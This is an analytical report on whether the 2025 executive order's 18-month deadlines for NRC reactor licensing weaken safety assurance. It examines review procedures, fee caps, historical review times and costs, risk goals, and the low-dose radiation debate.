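# Whether Speed Mandates in Nuclear Licensing Trade Away Safety Assurance

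## What a reactor license review does and what the deadlines require

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses the construction and operation of civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Its engineers and scientists check each proposal against safety rules. Up to five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, lead the agency. Licensing a new reactor has usually taken years. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Supporters of the order say earlier reviews were too slow and costly for the risk involved. Critics worry that deadlines will weaken an independent safety check at an agency that was already losing staff and coming under closer White House control.

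### The legal standard and the kinds of license

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the rules that implement it, the NRC may license a reactor only if it has reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety. Neither Congress nor the commission has defined "adequate" with a number. In practice, the NRC treats an application that meets its detailed regulations as meeting the standard, unless something unusual turns up. In a 1987 case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. The NRC may consider cost only when it asks for safety beyond that level.

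A developer can license a reactor by two main routes. In the two-step route, the developer first seeks a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then applies for an operating license once the design is final. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1961, reasoning that the NRC's predecessor could let construction begin with some safety questions open because it could still refuse the operating license. The other route is a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The NRC settles the design questions before construction starts, then verifies through inspections and tests listed in the license that the finished plant matches what it approved.

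A developer can also get parts of the work approved ahead of a combined license. A design certification approves a standard reactor design for reuse, and an early site permit approves a location. Another set of rules, Part 53, has been in effect since April 29, 2026. It offers the same kinds of license and, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), should make licensing advanced reactors faster and simpler.

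### One application, from first meeting to decision

The chemical company Dow, for example, is using the two-step route for Long Mott, its advanced reactor project in Texas. Like most developers of a new design, the project's backers talked to NRC staff well before they filed. In such talks, a developer may submit white papers or topical reports (stand-alone technical studies, for instance of a fuel, that a later application can cite) and learn where the staff expects problems. The talks are voluntary, and none of the deadlines discussed below covers the time they take. They can shorten the later review, and the NRC tells applicants that good preparation may take several months off the standard schedule.

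After an applicant files, the NRC conducts an acceptance review to check that the application is complete enough to examine. This review does not establish that the reactor is safe. If the NRC accepts the application, it adds it to the docket and sends the applicant a schedule and an estimate of the hours needed. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* gives the schedule for Long Mott as 18 months.

Specialists then divide the application among themselves for technical review. When they find a gap, they can send a formal request for additional information, which the applicant answers in writing. They can also hold an audit, in which they go through the applicant's underlying calculations and talk to the people who made them. In their memo *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update*, Kock and Bowman (2025), the acting heads of the two licensing offices, recommend replacing some formal requests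 with a quicker one, the request for confirmatory information. The staff write down what they understand to be the case, often after an audit, and ask the applicant to confirm it.

The findings go into the safety evaluation, which explains for each requirement why the staff does or does not consider the application sufficient. Kock and Bowman want reviewers to draft it early so that gaps become apparent while there is still time to fill them.

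A separate team examines effects on land, water and wildlife, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires. Much of that work is similar from one reactor to the next. The NRC wrote general findings from its *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026) into its regulations to make individual reviews more efficient.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that Congress set up, gives its own opinion on the safety case. Its advice does not bind the commission, and Trump's order told the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum. The law also requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects, to examine whether the staff did its job. A separate, contested hearing takes place when outside parties, such as residents or an environmental group, bring specific objections before NRC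 judges. The agency is rewriting the rules for both kinds of hearing. After the hearings, the NRC makes its final decision and, if it approves the application, issues the permit, usually with conditions. Long Mott's owners would then have to submit a second application before they could operate the plant.

### Why applicants pay by the hour

A 1952 statute encourages federal agencies to charge identifiable customers for services. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA) requires the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its budget, apart from some excluded activities. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency first bills applicants and licensees for the hours it spends on them, then collects the remainder from existing licensees as annual fees. The standard rate is $337 an hour, but advanced reactor applicants pay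 $154 because Congress removed overhead from their rate in 2024. For fiscal 2026, the NRC expected to collect $188.2 million for services and $630.6 million in annual fees.

The law ties the agency's total fees to its budget, so billing an applicant for an extra hour mostly reduces what the operating plants owe and brings the agency no more money that year. Trump's order was therefore not quite right to accuse the agency of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". A better complaint is that hourly billing makes applicants pay for a slow review even when they did nothing to slow it.

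### What Congress and the president required

Three instruments now press on the length of a review, and they differ in reach and in force.

| | NEIMA milestone schedules | ADVANCE Act, section 207 | Executive Order 14300, section 5(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Every type of application that needs a safety evaluation | Combined licenses for familiar designs at existing nuclear sites | Every type of application |
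| Limit for a new reactor | 18 months | 18 months for the safety and environmental reviews, 24 for hearings, 25 for the decision | 18 months |
| Starts at | Acceptance | Acceptance | "First required step", which the NRC takes to be acceptance |
| Ends at | Final safety evaluation | Final decision | Final decision |
| If the NRC is late | It must report the delay | It must report the delay | It cannot bill past a fee cap |

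NEIMA required the NRC to publish milestone schedules but let the agency choose their length. The NRC's earlier schedule allowed 36 months for a construction permit, 42 for the operating license of a conventional water-cooled reactor, and 30 to 42 for a combined license. On May 23, 2025, the day Trump signed the order, all three became 18 months, and the schedule for license renewals became 12. By Kock and Bowman's figures, the cut averaged about 47 percent across all application types. According to the NRC's *Generic Schedules*, a milestone measures only the time from acceptance to the final safety evaluation, so the NRC can meet it before holding a hearing and deciding on the application.

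Congress set its own deadlines in the *Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act of 2024* (2024), the ADVANCE Act. Section 207 sets them for a narrow group of combined license applications. According to the NRC's *Combined License Review Performance and Reporting* (2026), the design must already be certified or closely resemble one the NRC has licensed, and the site must be one where a commercial reactor runs or used to run, or be right beside such a site. If the NRC misses a deadline, its top staff official has 30 days to inform the commission. If the delay reaches 90 days, Congress must receive an explanation and a plan for finishing.

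Section 5(a) of the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), is much broader. It calls for a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor "of any type", and within a year on an application to keep an existing reactor running. These are maximums, and the NRC is to set shorter limits where it can. Congress had allowed 25 months for the easiest applications, those with a known design on a known site. Less than a year later, the president allowed 18 months for all new reactor applications, including those for first-of-a-kind designs.

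Two phrases in the order are ambiguous. The first, "an application to construct and operate", fits a combined license well, but the two-step route involves two applications. The NRC's schedules allow 18 months for each, so a reactor on that route can be under review for three years in total. The second phrase, "the first required step in the regulatory process", concerns when the time limit starts. Some companies and groups that commented on the fee rule wanted it to start at filing. The NRC refused, saying it cannot judge how much work an application needs until it has a complete one. The acceptance review therefore does not count against the limit.

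Under the order, the regulations also "should not provide for tolling", or pausing the deadline clock, "except in instances of applicant failure". The NRC has since defined applicant failure, for its fee caps, as a problem that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that will bring substantial delay or a significant increase in work. A government shutdown does not qualify, and it seems that a hard technical question that arises in month 15 through nobody's fault would not either. This is a gap for novel reactors, where such questions are most likely.

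None of the three instruments turns a missed deadline into an approval. The order applies only "consistent with applicable law", so the adequate protection standard still comes first, and the order's terms give nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The president can still pressure the agency in other ways, and the NRC has told applicants that it will meet the 18-month deadline. But its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe" and that the staff would take more time if a review needed it (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

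### What is in force

The revised milestones have applied since May 2025. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes them as an interim step towards meeting the order's requirements.

The fee caps, which took effect on October 1, 2026, are the only part of section 5(a) that the NRC has put into a binding regulation. A cap covers the work from acceptance of the application to the final decision, though the NRC generally does not bill applicants for contested hearings. The agency must set a lower cap tailored to each application if it can, and it may raise a cap only because of a failure by the applicant. If the work costs more than the cap for any other reason, the NRC must finish the review without charging the excess to the applicant or to other licensees.

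The regulation lists each new-reactor cap twice, at the ordinary rate and at the reduced one, and from the pair one can work out the effort the NRC had in mind. For a construction permit, with *h* staff hours and *c* dollars of outside contracts,

337*h* + *c* = 18,334,000 and 154*h* + *c* = 10,007,000,

which gives about 45,500 hours and $3 million in contracts. An NRC employee does 1,481 hours of direct work a year by the agency's count, so this is roughly 20 people working full time for 18 months. The same sum for other licenses gives:

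| Application | Cap | Cap for advanced reactors | Implied staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million | 45,500 |
| Operating license | $21.7 million | $10.7 million | 60,000 |
| Combined license, nothing approved beforehand | $30.1 million | $14.6 million | 85,000 |
| Combined license, site and design already approved | $15.0 million | $7.7 million | 40,000 |

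These are ceilings for a whole category, and a simple application should come in well below them.

The NRC has not yet put the fixed deadlines into a regulation. It has left them to "a future rulemaking", and its answers to comments on the fee rule discuss only what would happen "should" they be established. The order required every rule it called for to be finished by November 23, 2026, and in March the agency still expected to meet that date, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September Nieh was speaking of "well into next year". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1, lists no rule with fixed deadlines in its title and shows more than a dozen others due to become final between January and March 2027. One of those is a broad rule on reactor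 licensing, but it probably does not include the deadlines, because the NRC proposed it in July and in August or later its schedules page still listed them as the subject of a future rulemaking.

### Safety and safety assurance

Whether a faster review sacrifices anything depends on the difference between safety and safety assurance, which the legal standard already recognizes. Adequate protection concerns safety, meaning how likely the reactor is to release radiation and how much, while reasonable assurance concerns what the regulator has good grounds to believe about that safety. A design can be safe even if nobody has reviewed it, and a careful review can still approve a flawed design. Review improves safety itself only when a reviewer catches an error that the company then corrects, or when the company does the analysis properly from the start because it expects hard questions.

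Hurrying the license for a safe reactor therefore reduces assurance without making anyone less safe. But the NRC cannot know beforehand which designs are safe, and the statute forbids it to license one in the hope that it is. Years without an accident would not settle the dispute, because serious accidents are so rare that a weakened review could go unnoticed for a long time.

A review can be shortened without reducing assurance. Some of the time in older reviews was spent waiting, because a file sat in a queue or one step began only after another had ended. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews, better management and the way the NRC engaged the ACRS with taking up to eight months off construction permit schedules. Avoiding repeated work can also shorten a review. The hours implied by the fee caps for a combined license fall by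 more than half when the application uses an approved site and a certified design, and this doesn't reduce assurance because the NRC has already examined both.

Other savings come from examining less, as when the staff no longer repeats a calculation independently or a reviewer decides not to ask a question. It is hard to know whether the skipped work would have been wasted without doing it. Many of the NRC's current measures could either remove waste or weaken the review. A request for confirmatory information, for example, saves weeks if the staff has understood the design correctly, but if it has not, an open question would have been more likely to reveal the mistake. Kock and Bowman also describe a way of scoping reviews by risk, which in a trial cut 500 hours from the initial estimates for two applications. Nothing is lost if the staff ranked the risks correctly, but otherwise the hours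 may have been cut from the part of the review that needed them.

In fiscal 2024, the first year after the NRC changed how it set schedules for operating reactors, reviews became 18 percent shorter while the hours spent on them fell by only 6 percent. This is a rough, early indication that the time saved came more from less waiting than from less checking. The agency has since set a goal of cutting both by 15 percent from past performance for most licensing actions. Neither that goal nor the order distinguishes idle time from useful work. The order fixes the total time and leaves the staff to decide what to give up on each application.

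## How long reviews have taken and what they have cost

The argument for an 18-month limit starts with how long past reviews took. In the mid-1960s, a utility could get permission to build a reactor in about a year. By the 2010s, a combined license took about seven years on average. Both figures are accurate, but they cover different kinds of approval, and some of the delay had causes that a deadline on the NRC would not have removed.

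### Construction permits in the 1960s and 1970s

Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, a 1979 study of a dozen years of licensing cases, found that utilities applying for a construction permit in 1966 waited an average of 13 months. Those applying in 1970 waited 37.7 months, which later accounts round down to 37. Comparing those two years gives the largest increase available. Applications from 1972 took 24 months, and those from 1973 took 27.

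Utilities that applied for licenses around 1970 faced delays. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to review environmental effects far more thoroughly, even for plants already under construction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, major licensing stopped for 17 months, until May 1972, and at the start of that year 65 applications for 97 reactors were waiting. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the agency's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half.

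Cohen found that licensing delays came mainly from the staff's own work on real safety and environmental questions. Critics of the process had blamed outside objectors, but the objectors' procedural tactics mostly failed. One staff member explained that "we know more about what can go wrong", so there was more to check. Up to 1978, the agency had approved no application without requiring design changes. Cohen warned that proposals to streamline licensing might therefore threaten safety. However, much of the evidence came from published hearing decisions, which record what people argued about but not how efficiently the staff worked.

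### Reviews finished between 2005 and 2020

Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and the next large group of applications arrived only in the late 2000s. In *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (2021), Gilbert, White and Greenwald listed how long the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took for each review it completed from that group. They wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that supports advanced reactors. The table below summarizes their figures in months and adds one design, Westinghouse's AP1000, from the NRC's *Responses to Requests for Information* (2015), a set of answers to two senators.

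| Type of review | Number | Shortest | Longest | Average | Milestone before May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined license | 8 | 43 | 112 | 85 | 30 to 42 |
| Early site permit | 6 | 35 | 69 | 44 | 24 |
| Design certification | 4 | 42 | 106 | 62 | 42 |

The NRC adopted the milestones in the last column after it had issued all eight combined licenses. Each milestone covers the review only up to the final safety evaluation. The combined license reviews took an average of 78 months to reach that point, and only two, Summer in South Carolina (36 months) and Vogtle in Georgia (38 months), took less than 42.

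*Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023), written for Idaho National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that develops reactors, examines 13 mandatory hearings. Each added four to seven months after the staff had finished its review. None overturned the staff's findings, although two led to extra conditions, mainly because of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Burdick and colleagues conclude that the hearings serve little purpose. They may be right, but staff may also write better findings when they expect to defend them under oath, and a count of changed outcomes would not measure that benefit.

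### Staff hours and fees

A review's length in months is a poor guide to how much work it took. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the hours its staff spent on the safety and environmental parts of completed reviews, not counting talks before the application.

| Type of review | Fewest hours | Most hours | Average hours | Average contractor cost |
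|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined license (8 sites) | 44,269 | 178,160 | 89,261 | $5.0 million |
| Early site permit (6) | 14,626 | 64,940 | 29,104 | $2.8 million |
| Design certification (6) | 108,000 | 257,104 | 179,395 | Not available |

At 1,481 working hours a year, the average combined license took 60 years of one person's time, equivalent to only eight or nine people working full time for seven years. Smaller reviews also took much longer than the hours of work they required. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Licensing Resource Estimates* (2025) covers 803 amendments to operating reactor licenses between 2020 and 2024. The median amendment took 184 hours of work, about five weeks for one person, but 9.6 months to complete.

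The average for combined licenses also excludes the review of the reactor designs. All eight applications relied on designs that the NRC reviewed separately, at an average of about 179,000 hours per design. The first plant of a new type therefore needed roughly 270,000 hours. Under the new fee caps, a combined license with nothing approved beforehand has an implied ceiling of 85,000 hours, less than a third of that. Some of the drop is reasonable, since many new designs are smaller and reviewing a design for one site is narrower work than certifying it for general use. But small designs can still need long reviews. NuScale's took more than 250,000 hours and cost the company about $70 million in fees, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*.

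### Whether reviews grew more expensive

The best-known claim that NRC reviews became steadily more burdensome comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, whose members pay the fees. Its *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) states that the cost of design certifications rose more than fourfold over three decades, after inflation. The paper's own table shows a slightly smaller increase, from $24.1 million for the cheapest review to $94.8 million for the most expensive, in 2017 dollars, a ratio of 3.9. The NRC had not finished the most expensive review. Among the five completed reviews, the cost rose from $24.1 million to $78.4 million, a little over threefold.

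Part of that increase paid for the overhead in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hourly rate. The NRC told the senators that the support costs behind its fees rose from $127 million in fiscal 2000 to $474 million in 2011, partly because it changed what it counted as support. The institute adjusted for general inflation but not for this.

The number of questions the NRC asked is better evidence, because the hourly rate doesn't affect it. The NRC asked 2,317 questions about a design submitted in 1987 and 9,044 about one submitted in 2007. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that neither new rules nor worse applications can explain the increase, since the rules on what an application must contain changed little and companies modeled their applications on ones the NRC had recently approved. It concludes that some reviewers were asking for more than reasonable assurance requires. The count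 shows that scrutiny increased, but not whether the extra questions uncovered any problems.

The institute found that the cost of early site permits rose threefold over nine years. This finding is based on a handful of permits, and the review for one of the later ones, Vogtle, also covered a request to begin limited construction.

License renewals are a fairer test, because there are many of them and each review covers roughly the same question, whether an aging plant can safely run for another 20 years. In a 2023 blog post, *Is the NRC Ready to Meet the Moment?*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, claimed that as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gained experience with each type of review, nearly all types came to take at least twice as long, though it admitted that its data were "somewhat dated". The list that the NRC gave the senators has 46 approved renewals. The first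 ten took an average of 23 months and cost the applicants $2.6 million each. The last ten, approved between 2011 and 2015, averaged 39 months and $4.2 million, not adjusted for inflation. Without two very slow cases, the later average is 31 months. Renewal reviews did get slower, but by less than the institute claimed.

Review times may also have stopped rising before the deadlines were introduced. The last early site permit in the table, for Clinch River in Tennessee, took 35 months, about half as long as the one before it.

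Environmental reviews also became longer. In a Columbia University report, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, Bowen and Ponangi (2025) compared reviews from the 1970s with recent ones. For a sample of 26 construction permits issued between 1973 and 1978, the environmental review took an average of 1.45 years. The eight environmental statements they could find from such reviews averaged 254 pages without appendices. For the six recent combined licenses that had no earlier site permit, the statements averaged about 890 pages, and all six reviews took more than two years. The longest chapter, at 249 pages, covered alternatives such as another site or a gas-fired plant. The NRC did not prefer an alternative in any of the recent cases.

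The comparison of times should also count the second environmental review that reactors in the 1970s and 1980s went through for their operating licenses. It averaged another 3.13 years in Bowen and Ponangi's sample, bringing the total for the two stages to about 4.6 years. The durations that Gilbert and colleagues list for the six recent licenses average 4.4 years, so the total hardly changed. But the whole review now came before construction, where it could hold up a project, while the older operating license reviews went on as the plant was being built.

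Even so, environmental reviews seldom delayed a license. Bowen and Ponangi found that the safety review took longer than the environmental review for all eight combined licenses, sometimes by only a month. They also obtained staff hours for three projects through a freedom of information request, and environmental work made up 16, 25 and 38 percent of the total.

### What the averages leave out

The same problem affects the comparison of one year in 1966 with seven years in the 2010s, because a construction permit was only the first of two licenses. According to Gilbert and colleagues, before the 2025 cuts the NRC expected the two-step route to take six to seven years in total, close to the average for a combined license.

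Sources can also differ on how long the same review took. Gilbert and colleagues give 43 months for Summer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives 48, a difference of more than a quarter of an 18-month limit. According to the agency's notes, its count begins when it accepts an application, but the 48 months seem to run from filing, since Summer's owners applied in March 2008 and got their license in March 2012.

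Applicants who were in no hurry cause a larger distortion. By 2010, utilities had applied to build 28 reactors at 18 sites. Then the recession cut demand for electricity, and shale gas made gas-fired plants cheaper. The agency told the senators that by April 2015, eight of the 18 applicants had suspended all or part of their reviews and two had withdrawn, after it had billed those ten $121 million. Others kept going without any firm plan to build. The owners of Vogtle and Summer, who did start building, got their licenses in 44 and 43 months. The other six licenses took more than eight years on average, and none has led to a plant. Three and a half to four years is therefore a better estimate of how long the NRC needed when an applicant really wanted an answer, and that is still more than twice the new limit.

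The NRC's review times include time spent waiting for applicants. The agency notes that its durations for power uprates (permission to run an existing reactor at higher output) include periods when it put a review on hold because a company was slow to reply. The applications for the three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama are listed at 113 months of review before the owner withdrew them.

Design changes have a similar effect. Westinghouse amended the AP1000 after the NRC had certified it, and the agency spent 35 months on the amendment, finishing in late 2011. Vogtle and Summer, which both used the design, got their licenses a few months later. The owner of North Anna in Virginia switched to a different reactor during the review and later switched back, which helps explain why its license took 112 months, the longest of all. Incomplete applications must have lengthened reviews too. The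 NRC lists application quality and the applicant's responsiveness among its cost drivers, but it does not report how many months were lost to each, so nobody can fairly divide the total between the agency and the companies.

The NRC clearly caused some of the delay itself. At South Texas, its staff decided late in the review that a minority stake held by the Japanese company Toshiba amounted to illegal foreign control. A licensing board disagreed in 2014, and the commission upheld the board in 2015, about four years after the issue arose. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the project had spent over a billion dollars by then. The question did not concern whether the reactor would work safely, so an earlier ruling could have saved years without reducing safety checks. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance says more generally that many of the longest waits come from procedural choices the commission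 controls, including the form of hearings and the order in which managers and lawyers review a document.

The response to the Fukushima accident also drew staff away from licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told senators that 137 licensing actions had taken more than a year since the response began, some of them because both kinds of work needed the same specialists.

With only eight combined licenses, one unusual review can change the average considerably. Excluding the review that took the most hours lowers the average from 89,261 hours to about 76,600. The totals are also uncertain. The NRC gave Bowen and Ponangi a lower range for the same eight projects, 31,000 to 157,000 hours, probably because it counted less of the surrounding work.

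Most of these distortions make the NRC look slower than it was, but one has the opposite effect because the records include only companies that applied. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) argues that open-ended fees, due before a reactor earns any revenue, deter developers with little capital and new kinds of customers such as small towns. If so, the projects most burdened by the fees are missing from the records. Their number is hard to estimate because developers who gave up may also have lacked a customer or a workable design.

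### What a review adds to the price of a reactor

At the current rate of $337 an hour, the average combined license would cost $30.1 million in staff time. Contractor costs bring the total to $35.1 million. An advanced reactor developer, charged $154 an hour, would pay $18.8 million in total for the same work.

The applicant's own preparation costs are harder to estimate. The New Jersey utility PSEG spent about two-thirds as much preparing its site permit application as it paid the NRC to review it. Applying that ratio here gives $23.4 million, which is probably too low for a company that must also produce the safety analysis of a new design.

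Cohen cites a 1979 Congressional Budget Office estimate that each extra month of waiting for a construction permit cost about a third of one percent of the plant's construction cost, in interest and replacement electricity. A year's delay therefore cost 4 percent. Cohen also cites studies that put the figure twice as high, and one in which Rand Corporation researchers doubted that permit time had much effect on cost.

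The table applies these figures to a large reactor costing $10 billion and to a $100 million microreactor, a very small unit meant for places such as a remote town or a military base. Both prices are round numbers for illustration. The two new reactors at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion together.

| | Large reactor | Microreactor |
|---|---|---|
| NRC fees, including contractors | $35.1 million | $18.8 million |
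| Applicant's preparation | $23.4 million | $23.4 million |
| One year's delay | $400 million | $4 million |
| Total | $458.5 million | $46.2 million |
| Share of construction cost | 4.6 percent | 46 percent |

For the large reactor, fees are only about a third of one percent of the plant's cost, and delay accounts for almost all of the burden. The delay figure is also the least certain in the table. If a developer has committed only $500 million by the time it gets its license and pays 8 percent interest, a year of delay costs it $40 million rather than $400 million, and the total burden falls to about 1 percent of the plant's cost.

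For the microreactor, the delay hardly affects the price, but fees and preparation make up 42 percent of it. Burdick and colleagues say that, for small reactors in general, licensing costs do not shrink in proportion to the reactor's size. The new fee cap would save about $4 million, too little to change this much. For fees to make up as small a share of the microreactor's price as they do of the large reactor's, the NRC would have to finish the whole review in about 2,300 hours, the effort it now spends on a dozen routine license amendments.

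The example overstates the licensing cost per microreactor, because nobody plans to build just one. If 50 identical units shared the cost of the first review, and later reviews cost very little, licensing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of each. But the first customer still needs someone to pay for the first review. A deadline does little to help the developer with that unless the NRC also spends fewer hours on the application.

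## Whether the burden of review matches the risk

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, says the NRC tried to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" and gave too little thought to how that caution harmed the country. This claim can be tested against the NRC's numerical goals for reactor safety and researchers' estimates of how many people other sources of electricity kill. These figures support the order fairly well for the plants now running, but they give much weaker support for reviewing new designs less.

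### The NRC's safety goals

In 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the NRC adopted a policy on how safe reactors should be. One aim was that nuclear power should pose no more risk to society than competing ways of generating electricity. The policy included two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

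Lecture notes by Kadak (2008), a nuclear engineer at MIT, give an American's yearly risk of dying of cancer as 200 in 100,000. The cancer objective allows a plant to add a thousandth of that, or 2 in a million. The notes put road deaths at 15 in 100,000. Falls, poisonings and other accidents bring the total to roughly 50 in 100,000, so the objective for prompt deaths is about 5 in 10 million.

To show directly that a plant meets these objectives, a company has to model the weather, the evacuation and the dose each neighbor would receive. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from What is Nuclear, explains two simpler measures that the NRC accepts instead. Core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability of serious damage to the fuel, should be below 1 in 10,000 and is used in place of the cancer objective. Large early release frequency, the estimated yearly probability of a large release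 of radioactive material before the neighbors can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000 and is used in place of the objective for prompt deaths.

A plant exactly at the core damage goal meets the cancer objective as long as an accident gives the average neighbor less than a 2 percent chance of fatal cancer, since 0.02 × 1/10,000 is 2 in a million. For a large early release, the corresponding limit on the chance of a prompt death is 5 percent.

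For new designs, the NRC also looks for a frequency of large releases, early or late, below 1 in a million. It never settled how much radioactivity counts as "large". Japan's regulator uses 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, about a hundredth of what escaped from Fukushima.

None of these numbers is a legal limit. The commission told its staff to describe them in the policy as NRC "goals", so a plant can miss one and still provide adequate protection. Part 53, the new licensing rules, gives risk estimates more weight. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called the proposed requirement to show compliance with an overall risk measure a departure from past practice. The final rule kept a version of that requirement, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). An applicant who chooses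 Part 53 needs a believable risk estimate to get a license.

### What the estimates say

The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail for the fuel to be damaged, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, all its backup generators fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and operators then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 10. That sequence would damage the core once every 200,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the core damage frequency.

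| | Core damage, per reactor per year | Large release, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| NRC goal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 if early; 1 in 1 million for new designs |
| Most operating US reactors | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Westinghouse AP1000 | 5 in 10 million | 6 in 100 million |
| NuScale's first design, faults inside the plant only | 3 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |

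The figures for the AP1000 and NuScale designs are the developers' own. If the figures are right, the AP1000's core damage frequency is about 200 times lower than the goal, and NuScale's is more than 300,000 times lower.

The accident record looks worse. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). The rate is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 if Fukushima counts once. Apostolakis, a risk analyst and former NRC commissioner, considers such global averages of little use to a regulator because they treat past, present and future reactors as interchangeable. His objection is strong for Chernobyl, a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, but weaker for Three Mile Island and Fukushima, where the reactors were water-cooled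 and of American design.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, has compiled death rates that cover both accidents and air pollution. Its fossil fuel figures come from a 2007 study of European power plants by Markandya and Wilkinson in *The Lancet*.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
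| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths were due to the evacuation. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl run much higher. A scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, put them at 27,000. Using that number raises the nuclear rate to about 0.3, still a ninth of the rate for gas.

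The NRC's goals are strict by this standard. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor has a large release frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a release would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. That is about 0.013 deaths per TWh, roughly 1/200 of the rate for gas. No regulator holds gas plants to a similar goal, so the order's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit.

But these death rates come from reactors that were reviewed, and nobody knows how the same plants would have performed without the design changes reviewers required.

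### The dispute over low doses

The order's main scientific complaint concerns how the NRC treats small amounts of radiation. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero:

extra risk of fatal cancer = *k* × dose,

where *k* is about 5 in 10,000 per rem. The rem is the American unit of dose, adjusted for biological harm, and natural sources give the average American about 0.3 rem, or 300 millirem, a year. Half the dose carries half the risk, and no dose is completely safe.

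If every dose does some harm, it makes sense to keep doses below the legal limits when doing so is cheap. This rule is called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that plant operators have to stay under the maximum doses and also keep trying to push doses lower.

Direct evidence at low doses is hard to get. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, and the model predicts that exposure to 25 millirem a year for 70 years adds 0.09 percentage points to that risk. To detect a difference that small with the usual statistical standards, researchers would have to follow two groups of about three million people each for life, and the groups would have to smoke, eat and age alike. Large studies of radiation workers partly avoid this problem. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look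 at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), results so far from two of them support a linear relationship for some cancers even at low doses.

Opponents of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received at once. Some even believe that small doses are good for you. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions based partly on that idea, finding no compelling evidence for it. It also defended ALARA, on the grounds that the rule requires reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose.

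In July 2026, the NRC proposed to keep the linear model and drop ALARA. The order had called the model unsound, but the agency found no accepted alternative it could use in regulation. It also considered replacing the model with a fixed safe dose, but concluded that the science does not support a simple pass-or-fail limit. It cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold for cancer at no more than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem a year that workers may receive.

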